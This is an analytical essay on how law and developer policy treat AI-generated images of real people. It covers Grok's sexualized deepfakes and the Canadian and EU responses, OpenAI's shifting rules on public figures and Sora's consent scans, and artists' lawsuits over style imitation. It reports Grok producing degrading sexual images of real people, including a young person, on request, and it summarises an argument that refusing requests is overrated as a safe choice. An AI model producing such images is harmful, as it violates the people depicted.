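The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the argument because X Corp. and xAI, unlike a camera maker, receive the photo and the request and process them commercially with a tool they built and host. Their privacy policies describe collecting this material. The Commissioner also held that a fake picture of a recognisable person is personal information about that person, even though the picture is false. Sexualized pictures are sensitive, nobody who posts a holiday photo expects it to be used this way, and the risk of serious harm is high, so the companies needed express consent, which they did not have.

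The Commissioner's second finding would stand even if consent were impossible to check. Canadian law lets a company use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. An image editor is a legitimate product, but the Commissioner found that one that undresses people without their agreement is not, and that xAI could have built a safer editor at comparable cost. The Commissioner accepted that verifying everyone's consent may be impractical on a service like X, but the companies had created that difficulty through their own design choices, so they had to prevent such images from being made instead.

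This reasoning is strongest against @Grok, because xAI's own account published the picture. It is weaker against a developer whose model someone runs on a home computer, since that developer never receives the photo. It could also reach too far, because even cleaning up the background of a colleague's portrait processes the colleague's personal information, and requiring express consent for that would make photo editing nearly impossible. The Commissioner avoided this problem by tying express consent to sensitivity, expectation and harm, and by limiting the investigation to sexualized images.

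Users remain responsible for what they make even when the provider is also at fault. On 3 January Musk promised that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, and a provider can keep that promise while accepting its own duty. Police have to find offenders one at a time, usually after the harm, whereas a provider can stop thousands of requests with one change, as the fall in @Grok's output in mid-January showed.

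The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, arguing that new measures made a suspension unnecessary. These included better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and tighter limits on non-paying users. They agreed to an annual audit by an outside firm, regular monitoring and quarterly reports with statistics. The Commissioner found the complaints well-founded but left them unresolved, because the companies had described their safeguards without showing that they worked. The Commissioner cannot issue fines under PIPEDA.

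In the same month, reporters found sexualized images and videos of famous women still hosted on Grok's website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the companies removed them after the reporters asked. Some of these may have been older than the new safeguards, so finding them is better evidence of poor clean-up than of a failing filter.

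### The European ban

The European Union puts the duty directly on the provider. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a prohibition to the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026.

The prohibition covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts as intimate parts. The person must look realistic, which excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. The scene can be implausible, so a believable nude of a colleague on the moon would still be covered.

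The ban does not apply if the person depicted has consented to that particular image. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit.

The law separates providers, who put AI systems on the market, from deployers, who use them. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make such material, as with a nudification app. A provider also breaks the law if the system has another purpose, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards mentioned in the recitals include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and providing channels for reporting abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, and the provider must correct misuse when it becomes known.

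A general-purpose generator is therefore illegal if its safeguards are weak, even if its owner never wanted such images, but not if it produces one forbidden image despite good safeguards. Providers must also plan for foreseeable circumvention, so the dispute over whether Grok's users found clever wording or simply asked would matter less than the companies might hope. The recitals take account of how a developer releases a system, including open-source release, so a company that publishes open weights may have to do less afterwards than one that runs a website, though the recitals do not specify how much less.

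A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, not by producing it accidentally. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so the ban probably doesn't cover someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home, which leaves such cases to national criminal law. AI Forensics complained that the Union's rules on violence against women require member states to criminalise such fakes only once someone has made them accessible to many people.

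### American and British law

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It treats a "digital forgery" like a real photograph if a reasonable viewer could not tell the difference. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The Act also criminalizes threats to publish, but not making an image and keeping it.

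The second half of the Act covers removal. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to take down such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this. The duty helps someone whose picture @Grok posts on X, but it offers little to someone whose picture exists only in a private chat with a generator, because the Act has no rule about what a generator may produce. Even on a public platform, the victim has to find the picture first, and many people can see it in a busy thread before the 48 hours are up.

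The law in England and Wales restricts the requester further. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image without consent, including one that only appears to show the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of intentionally creating such an image of an adult and of requesting one, which came into force in February 2026. Creating the image can be a crime even if the maker doesn't plan to share it or want to cause distress. The maker of the perfectly secret deepfake in Öhman's example would therefore probably be committing a crime in London. Parliament has settled the legal question, though philosophers still disagree about the moral one, and the police are unlikely to discover an image that nobody else sees.

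British platforms also have their own duties, and the communications regulator Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, for breaches. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Governments reacted quickly to Grok. According to AI Forensics' timeline, French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok and Ofcom began investigating X. California's attorney general followed on 14 January. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026) reports that the UK's Information Commissioner looked into the use of personal data.

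Regulators have been slower to reach conclusions. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October. The European Commission has been investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treated the outcome as still open on 3 December. X has published three annual risk reports under that law, and none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in these reports because it is either part of X's service or closely tied to it. She also mentions lawsuits against xAI, including claims that the company left out guardrails standard in the industry. Nothing she cites shows that a court has tested these allegations.

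Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced the law it already had. The new ban does cover more, because the AI Act applies to the system wherever people use it. The Digital Services Act covers X but not Grok's separate app and website, so a company under pressure could move a feature from X to the app or website. The July amendments also give the Commission the power to supervise AI built into very large platforms, so one authority can look at both the platform and the AI.

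Enforcement of the ban has barely begun. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The one site that was no longer reachable was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a law, but the result is worrying because a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover does little to deter an operator whom nobody can find.

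The Commission has therefore turned to companies it can find, demanding information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop nudification apps from spreading through their services (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). In January, Apple and Google had left Grok in their app stores, although both had removed smaller apps that did the same thing. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

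### Swimwear and other disputed cases

Much of what alarmed people in January would probably be legal for a provider under the new European ban. The ban does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, such as the colleague in an ordinary swimsuit. It could cover pictures of people in transparent or very small bikinis, like those CCDH found in its sample. The American definition is similar but also covers sexual fluids on a person's body. The English one is wider because it can include someone covered only by underwear, but it does not mention swimwear. X's own rule is stricter on this point than any of these laws because it forbids edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

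AI Forensics thinks the legal definitions are too narrow, and gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The example is good because what humiliates a person depends on how they choose to appear. But that standard is hard to write into a law with large fines, since a provider cannot know what each person considers exposing. A company can set a simpler rule that its generator won't remove a real person's clothing in an uploaded photo or make it skimpier. This rule covers the hijab and most swimwear edits, but it also blocks some holiday pictures and online fitting rooms. The European law expressly allows fitting-room apps that expose no intimate parts, and a developer that wants to offer one could limit it to a shop's catalogue and fixed, neutral poses.

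Some of the people refused will be asking about a photo of themselves. They wrong nobody, but the generator cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it is the one making the request. Bouchaud describes a post in which a young person asked @Grok for a harmless picture of herself, after which other users asked for degrading and sexual versions and @Grok complied. For swimwear, a service might reasonably accept a logged-in user's word that the photo is of them if it also checks that the face matches the account holder's. The case for doing so is weaker for nudity, because the risk from a mistake is much greater and users who want a nude picture of themselves can take one.

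The European law does not forbid services that make explicit images of consenting adults, but the provider of a system intended for this must have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. This requirement is rightly demanding, because the user who wants the picture is the person most likely to claim consent falsely. The Canadian Commissioner noted that the companies' terms did not seem to rule out consensual sexualized deepfakes, even though neither company could tell them from nonconsensual ones. If the provider of a general-purpose generator cannot verify consent, it has good reason to block explicit images of all real people.

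When a sexualized image shows an invented adult, there is no third party to protect. The European ban does not cover such images, and a developer that refuses them needs another reason, such as the age of its users or the taste of its customers. This exception applies only if the person is really invented. A user who describes a neighbour closely enough for others to recognise her is asking for an image of her, even if the user gives her a different name.

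The same rule allows most nude art. A generator may produce a reclining nude in the style of an oil painting, or a stylised nude that does not realistically show an identifiable person. The ban covers a photographically exact nude of a real neighbour if a generator makes it, but not if an artist paints it by hand, because the AI Act does not cover painters. This difference is defensible mainly because far more people can use a generator than can paint that well.

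In a picture that is already explicit, changing the background, adding text or adjusting the contrast does not count as manipulation under the ban, provided that the edit exposes nothing more and does not change the sexual activity shown. Photographers need this exception to retouch explicit pictures of consenting models. It also means that the ban does not cover sharpening somebody's stolen intimate photo, although sharing the result may still be a crime.

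None of these exceptions extends to minors. The European ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material has no consent clause, because neither a child nor a parent can authorise such an image. The ban also covers wholly synthetic pictures. Its only exception is for activities that national law permits, such as criminal investigations and tests of a system's safeguards. Generators and filters also judge age poorly from a face. In Bouchaud's study, the women in @Grok's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, close enough to 18 that a system which allows sexualized images of apparent adults will sometimes mistake a child for an adult. A developer therefore has to set the cut-off well above 18 and accept that the system will refuse some pictures of young adults.

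## When may a generator show a real person without asking them?

A picture that isn't sexual can still matter a great deal to the person in it, as the fake arrest of the colleague does. The law on these pictures is patchier than the law on sexual ones, and developers have changed their rules for them more often. In 2023, OpenAI's generator refused to show public figures. In March 2025 it began to show them unless they objected, and later that year OpenAI's video app, Sora, was supposed to show people only if they had agreed.

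### From blocking public figures to letting them object

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 worked through ChatGPT, which rewrote each request before passing it on. When a prompt asked for Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a Hawaiian beach, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader". The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links this substitution to worries about false information and to ethical questions about consent and misrepresentation.

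Removing names did not keep all public figures out of the images. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images showed public figures, some of whom the requester had not named. OpenAI therefore added more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a filter on finished images. It then tested the system with 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures. They appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's. Of 500 harder prompts from the trial, 0.7% still produced a public figure. The system refused about 63% of those prompts, and the rest produced images without a public figure.

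That protects the people depicted well, but it served requesters poorly. OpenAI notes that the trial prompts were less explicit requests for public figures than the artificial prompts were, so some refusals may have gone to people who wanted something else. Even when the generator produced an image, it might not have been what the user needed. For example, a picture of an anonymous politician with a ukulele doesn't work as a joke about Kim.

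In March 2025 OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures, citing the value of educational, historical, satirical and political images. Public figures could opt out. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, and it applied the same limits on violence, hate and erotic content as it did for uploaded photos of anyone.

Joanne Jang gave a fuller argument in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. A developer that blocks public figures has to decide who is one, and Jang did not want OpenAI to judge who is "important enough". An opt-out list lets each person decide whether to be shown. Jang also thought that developers overrate the safety of refusing, because they can easily imagine the worst use of a meme but nobody counts the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents. Jang objected to having to justify small everyday benefits against hypothetical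 disasters, and argued that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create, partly because each launch reveals good uses that the employees had not thought of.

Jang's argument is persuasive against the DALL·E 3 block, which treated the ukulele image and a fake arrest alike, but it is less persuasive as a general argument. She compares small benefits with unlikely harms as if the same people received both, but the requester enjoys the meme while the person in it bears the risk. Her appeal to equal treatment is also weaker than it seems, because some people can use an opt-out list far more easily than others.

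### Who has to act

Opt-out leaves the work to the third party, who has to know that the generator exists, suspect that it can depict them, find out how to object, prove who they are, and repeat all this with every other developer. An actor can have an agent do this, but the accountant in Leeds would have to do it alone, and would probably think of it only after an unpleasant picture had circulated. An opt-out list also has no effect on a model with open weights once somebody runs it at home.

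It isn't clear that the accountant could opt out. According to OpenAI's system card, the opt-out is for public figures, whereas Jang says it is for "anyone who can be depicted by our models". For typed requests, the two descriptions cover nearly the same people, because the generator has learned only famous faces. Once a requester can upload a photo, Jang's description covers almost everybody. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, the group for which the difference matters.

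An opt-in rule protects people who do nothing, but a strict version would be a nuisance. Someone making a collage for a friend's fortieth birthday might need permission from the nine other people in a holiday photo, few of whom would seriously object to being shown in a paper hat. For private people in ordinary pictures, the choice between opt-in and opt-out therefore matters less than the limits on what a picture may show. To protect a colleague from being shown in a fake arrest, a generator needs to refuse to invent a realistic crime for anyone, whether or not they have registered a preference.

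### How to recognise someone who has opted out

The simplest method is a list of blocked names, which requires no photographs. It can stop a typed request for a named person, but it will also block harmless requests about others with the same name. DALL·E 3's testers found that a description could sometimes produce a public figure the requester hadn't named, and an uploaded photo usually comes without a name.

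A developer can use its existing models to recognise famous people. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3, it had GPT-4 identify the faces in the images and people review the labels, so nobody had to send in a portrait. Models can't recognise a private person this way, so the developer needs a reference to compare with. This would normally be a template, a set of numbers computed from the face. The developer can delete the original photo and keep only the template, but a template that can identify someone among millions of pictures is still a record of their face. Jang did not explain how OpenAI would recognise the people on its list.

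If private people could join a face list, those who least want a company to process their faces would therefore have to submit them to join. The company would also have to scan the faces of people who never joined, to check whether they match anyone on the list.

Mistakes grow with the list too. Suppose that comparing an unlisted face with one template gives a false match with probability p, and that errors are independent. With N people on the list, the chance of at least one false match is

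1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p when that product is small. If p were one in a million, a list of 1,000 people would wrongly block about one innocent face in 1,000. A list of 100,000 would block nearly one in ten. The developer could demand a closer match, but the system would then miss more of the people it is meant to protect.

Opt-in is easier on this point because the service stores templates only for people who have agreed. When a user uploads a picture of themselves, the service compares it only with the account holder's template, so it can refuse pictures of anyone else without identifying them. But it also has to refuse to show many people, including some who would have been happy to appear.

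### What happened on Sora

Sora, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, was a social app for short AI-made videos. According to iAfrica, its main feature, "cameos" (later renamed "characters"), let users scan their faces so that the app could put them into realistic videos. Users could also make their likeness public for others to use.

The scan was the proof of consent. It is better evidence than a requester's assurance because the person has to take part, but it works only if the software can tell a living face from a photo of someone else held up to the camera. It is less clear what the person agrees to, since someone who lets the public use their face has not seen the videos that strangers will make. According to Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed to be surprised that people did not want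 their cameos to say offensive things. Benn's point that consent covers particular uses gives reason to expect that objection. A licence to use someone's face needs terms about content, much as an actor's contract does.

Enrolment also did not protect people whom the model could draw without a scan. Ubergizmo (2026) reports that deepfakes of celebrities, political leaders and historical figures quickly filled the app, despite OpenAI's stated restriction on showing public figures without consent. The actor Bryan Cranston was among those affected. In October 2025 he, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI issued a joint statement in which OpenAI promised stronger protection for people who had not opted in. An opt-in rule for faces needs both a way for willing people to enrol and a filter like DALL·E 3's for everyone else.

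Film studios had a similar dispute over their characters, and OpenAI changed its policy on protected characters to opt-in after the Motion Picture Association complained of copyright infringement. Private people have no trade association to win them a similar change.

OpenAI ended the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the version that other developers used. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that the company also decided against video generation in ChatGPT. The consent feature has therefore gone with the app, but the app's closure is poor evidence that licensed faces cannot work, because Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to concentrate on fewer products.

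OpenAI promised to permanently delete users' Sora data after any final period for exporting it. Deletion matters because consent is worth much less if people can't withdraw it. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that Equity, the British performers' union, failed to get producers to include a contractual right to the deletion of digital replicas in a proposed agreement.

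### People who can no longer answer

Some of Sora's most upsetting videos showed people who had died. ForkLog mentions deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. and the comedian Robin Williams, and Creative Bloq describes some of the King videos as racist. In October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King, and that representatives of other recently deceased figures could ask it to stop using those figures' likenesses.

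Neither opt-in nor opt-out suits the dead. Strict opt-in would rule out pictures of Napoleon, because no one has obvious authority to consent for him. DALL·E 3's block came close to this. ChatGPT rewrote a request for Nelson Mandela in a superhero costume as one for "a well-respected elderly black politician", a substitution of little use to a history teacher. Opt-out gives the decision to heirs, who may know what the dead person would have wanted but also have their own interests. They can license an advertisement the person would have hated, or object to an unflattering but true scene.

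Time since death is probably a better guide than consent alone. A daughter who receives fake videos of her late father has a grievance, but nobody alive was that close to Napoleon. Bosher's proposal for a right lasting 70 years after death would roughly reflect this difference, though a fixed period protects a forgotten actor and a dictator equally.

In many cases, the content of a picture is enough to decide whether to generate it, without asking the heirs. A racist video of King would be objectionable even if his estate had licensed it, while a drawing of him speaking at the March on Washington needs nobody's permission. A harder case is a realistic clip in which King endorses a policy that did not exist in his lifetime. It might be intended as a tribute, but it attributes to him an opinion he never expressed, and he cannot deny it as a living politician could.

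### Satire and news

An opt-in rule would let any politician block satire of themselves made with these tools, and an opt-out rule could have the same effect more slowly. OpenAI's published description of its opt-out did not exclude office-holders, so a minister's press team could block all users' cartoons of the minister with one request. This would undermine one of OpenAI's reasons for allowing public figures, which was to permit satire and political speech. A more consistent rule would let officials opt out of realistic pictures but not of obvious caricature.

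BGR criticised the 2025 policy for making deepfakes so easy, and recalled that Scarlett Johansson had objected to a deepfake video attacking Kanye West. The case illustrates a problem with exempting all satire. West, as the video's target, could expect mockery, but the freedom to mock him doesn't obviously include the freedom to use Johansson's likeness to do it. She could dislike West's conduct as much as the video's maker did and still want to choose her own words. A generator that allows political satire therefore has reason to be stricter about showing real people speaking for a cause than about showing the person being ridiculed.

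A reporter may want to illustrate a closed meeting that certainly took place, and the participants should not be able to prevent this under either default. But a photorealistic image of a meeting that no one photographed will mislead some readers, even if the article is accurate. Newspapers have long solved this problem by printing sketches when courts bar cameras.

There is less evidence that such images deceive people than that they exist. DALL·E 3's testers made realistic pictures of invented events, including political ones. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 warns that the new model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people and events. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, has pointed to Karsten Hønge, a member of parliament whose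 likeness people misused in hundreds of false posts about Greenland. The posts are a serious nuisance to him, but we can't tell from their number how many readers believed any of them.

### What the law requires

American law starts with the right of publicity, which exists mainly in state law and protects people against the unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or other identifying features. *Is This Real?* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, finds that AI impersonation will often violate this right, because synthetic media so often relies on viewers recognising someone. The right serves an actor well when a company copies their face for an advertisement, but it is less useful to the colleague in the arrest scene, whose face has no market value and whose tormentor is not selling anything. States have been adding civil and criminal liability for AI replicas,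 and some, including New York and New Hampshire, have separate rules for election material.

Free speech limits the right of publicity. In 2001 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of an artist who had sold T-shirts and prints bearing a drawing of the Three Stooges, a dead comedy trio whose rights a company owned. The court asked whether the artist had added enough creative expression to transform the likeness. It decided that a skilful, literal portrait did not do so, and the artist lost. Under this test, a caricature is more likely to be protected than an accurate portrait, so a generator's ability to produce exact likenesses would count against it. Courts elsewhere use other tests, and reporting on public affairs has wider protection than merchandise.

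The NO FAKES Act would give people a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, with exceptions including news, satire and parody. Congress had not passed it by late November 2026, when Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging lawmakers to pass it.

On 8 October 2026, Stampe introduced a Danish government bill that would ban sharing a realistic digital imitation of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent, whether or not they are famous. The bill would also protect artists against imitations of their performances. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes an exception for satire, parody and political or social criticism, which would not cover misinformation that seriously endangers others. The bill still needed parliament's approval in October, according to The News International's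 *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), and Stampe hoped it could take effect at the new year.

The Danish bill covers sharing, so it would mostly affect platforms, and Stampe wants them to remove illegal imitations quickly. It would not cover a picture that stays on the requester's phone. Stampe accepts that it will be difficult to decide what counts as satire and would leave that to the courts. Courts can take months and hear from both sides, which a generator can't do because it has to decide within seconds.

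British performers want a right that applies earlier, when a replica is made. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and others called for "personality rights" in an open letter to the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, reported on 30 November 2026. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, counted more than 6,000 signatories. In the text, which appears in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, the signatories ask that performers, politicians and members of the public all be able to prevent malicious replicas of their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness.

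English law already covers fake intimate images, so the signatories overstate the problem when they write that there are currently "no protections in place", though their claim is nearer the truth for other pictures. John Enser, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told reporters that British performers have no direct protection against digital replicas. Enser added that a deepfake of an actor may infringe intellectual property, but that the film studio could own the rights instead of the actor.

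Equity's plan combines opt-in and opt-out. Professional performers would have a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods, which is opt-in with a fee. Everyone could object to unauthorised replicas, but this may work more like opt-out for people who don't know a replica exists. The plan would help performers more than other people, although the letter is written on behalf of both.

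The government has promised a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year. The consultation had been due in the summer, as Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture and media committee, reminded the minister responsible in a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

### Would realism be a better test than identity?

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by paying less attention to who is in the picture. The generator could draw anyone as an obvious cartoon, but put a real person into a realistic invented scene only if that person agreed. It would need no list of public figures and no stored faces of people who object. It could draw Kim with his ukulele in pen and ink and make the birthday caricature, but it would either draw the arrest scene as a cartoon or refuse the request.

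Realism alone is too crude a test, because it would also catch the staff photo with a cleaner background, which is realistic and slightly false but which nobody minds. The arrest scene is different because a viewer who believed it would think worse of the colleague, or act on it. A better test is whether the picture looks like a record of something that did not happen, and whether believing it would matter. The generator can judge both from the request and the finished image more easily than it can judge whether someone is famous enough to be shown without permission.

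This test misses cruel cartoons of private people and advertisements that use someone's fame. If an office circulates a drawing of a colleague as a pig, it deceives nobody, but the colleague has none of the public power that makes such drawings of ministers useful. A cartoon of an actor on a cereal box doesn't deceive anyone either, but the manufacturer is using the actor's fame to sell cereal without paying for it. The policy therefore still has to consider who is shown when a picture degrades someone with no public role or is used as a commercial endorsement. In both cases, the developer can ask what the picture is for before it needs to recognise a face.

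Labels help when a drawing would not serve, as in a reconstruction of a historical event. Some people would allow any realistic version that carried a label, but viewers can miss it. Metadata and invisible watermarks inform only viewers who check with suitable software. Somebody can crop a visible label out of a picture, and a viewer who watches only half a video may not see it.

Somebody turned a photo from Stampe's profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She acknowledges that such a video may say "satire" at the end or appear on a satire page, but she still found it a violation to see her own face and body, in a photo she had taken herself, made into something that was not her. Her reaction fits Kirkpatrick's view that disclosure doesn't undo the original wrong. It doesn't settle the question, because politicians also dislike good cartoons, and her own bill would protect satire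 that she finds unpleasant. But a cartoon could have made the same joke about her without using her photograph to seem credible. When a requester asks for a realistic fake of a politician, a generator can offer a cartoon that keeps most of the political point, with a notice that the request was changed.

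## Does an artist have a claim against imitation of a style?

When a user asks for a portrait of a colleague in the style of a named living illustrator, the portrait doesn't show the illustrator, misrepresent them or expose them to ridicule. But the user typed the illustrator's name, and the generator can probably imitate the style only because it was trained on the illustrator's pictures. The law protects the illustrator much less than it protects a person whose face is in the image, and people still disagree about whether illustrators deserve more protection.

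### Four kinds of copying

People who argue about AI and art often mean different things by "copying". An image generator can involve the illustrator in four ways:

- It copies a work when it reproduces a particular drawing. A developer also copies works when it downloads them for training.
- It copies a character when it draws a figure the illustrator invented, even in a scene the illustrator never drew.
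- It copies a style when it draws something new, such as the colleague, with the illustrator's line, colours and way of arranging a page.
- It treats the illustrator's name as a command when typing the name is what produces the resemblance.

Copyright covers works and usually characters that are distinctive enough, but it does not cover a style by itself. Laws on endorsement and publicity cover the use of a name.

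The artist's name should be a separate item on the list because it lets a requester ask for a style without knowing what defines it. In its documentation for DALL·E 3, for example, OpenAI paired two requests for a cat with abstract features and bold colours, one of which also called the cat "Picasso-inspired". The name is also the part of the request that a developer can most easily detect.

### Why copyright stops short of style

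Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular lines, colours and arrangement of a work, but not ideas or methods. A style is closer to a method, because it can be used to make any number of pictures, including ones its originator never thought of. If the law protected styles, the first Impressionist could have stopped the others or charged them, and in most of Europe the painter's heirs could have done the same for 70 years after the painter's death. Courts would also have to decide where one watercolourist's style ends and another's begins. The illustrator benefits from this freedom too, because they almost certainly learned from other artists.

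The boundary between style and protected expression is not clear. In 1987 a federal court in New York ruled that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, which shows the world as seen from Manhattan. The judge called style one ingredient of expression. But the poster's makers had also copied details of Steinberg's buildings and the layout of his view, so the case doesn't show that copying style alone would have been infringement.

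In a current case, EVOX Productions says that about 104,000 of its car photographs were used to train Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability answers that, in its complaint about the generated images, EVOX seeks to protect only a "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability has a point, because a great many car dealers want exactly that look. But car photographers don't design the cars, so the lighting and angle are much of what they contribute. The court has set a hearing for 11 January 2027.

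### What the main cases are about

Reports often describe the best-known lawsuits as fights over style, but style is a small part of them.

| Case | Work | Character | Style | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen v. Stability AI | Yes, mainly in training | No | Yes, against Midjourney only | Yes, against Midjourney only |
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | Yes, in training | Yes, the main issue | Only as part of a character's look | No |
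| Getty Images v. Stability AI | Yes | No | No | No, although Getty also sued over its trade marks |

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz complained in January 2023 that Stable Diffusion could produce pictures "in the style of" particular artists. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* reports that they conceded no output was likely to closely match any specific training image. Their copyright claims therefore depend heavily on what happened before any user typed a request. *Stability AI Copyright Lawsuit ruling*, the court's August 2024 order, records their argument that the training collection LAION-5B contains only web addresses, so anyone training on it must first download the pictures. The artists also argue that the model is itself an infringing copy. According to JIPEL, a New York University law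 journal, the judge found this plausible but said it depended on whether their works exist inside the system in some form.

The claims about names and style are against Midjourney, another image generator. Its chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists on the company's Discord server, and some of the plaintiffs say they were on it (The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* describes the allegation). The judge dismissed an earlier claim based on the right of publicity, but he let the artists argue that a reasonable customer might think they endorsed the product (Loeb & Loeb, *Andersen v. Stability*, 2024). He also let them argue that Midjourney profits from imitating their trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise where a product comes from, such as the shape of a bottle.

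The trade dress claim comes closest to giving an artist a right in a style. It has only survived a motion to dismiss, which means it could succeed if the artists prove what they allege. They would have to show that buyers treat the look as a sign of who made the picture, and most working illustrators aren't famous enough for that. The court has set no trial date, and the hearing that could decide the case without a trial is scheduled for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

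**Disney and Universal v. Midjourney.** The studios accuse Midjourney of copying their characters both in training and in the pictures it delivers to subscribers. According to Naraghi's *Major Studios Strike Back*, the complaint uses pictures of Yoda, among others, to show how close the copies are. The studios have a stronger position than the Andersen plaintiffs because a court can compare the generated Yoda with the studio's own. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* points out that a recognisable character could infringe copyright even if courts decide that the training was lawful. However, Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* notes that the studios may have to prove their case picture by picture, since outputs vary.

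In June 2026 a judge refused Midjourney's request that the studios disclose the prompts that had failed to produce the material in their complaint (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Those prompts could have shown whether the characters appear readily or only after many attempts. In September the court approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

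Midjourney also denies responsibility for what its users make. It relies on precedent that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios, now joined by Warner Bros., reply that the Supreme Court's March ruling on internet providers still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney's motion was still pending in October. Its argument resembles xAI's claim that users bear the main responsibility for their pictures, and it has a similar weakness, because Midjourney's own model draws the character.

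In **Getty Images v. Stability AI**, Getty's claims concern the photographs it licenses and its trade marks. In London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the main remaining copyright claim, holding that the model is not an "infringing copy" because it does not store copies of the photographs. Getty won a limited finding on trade marks. It took the copyright point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

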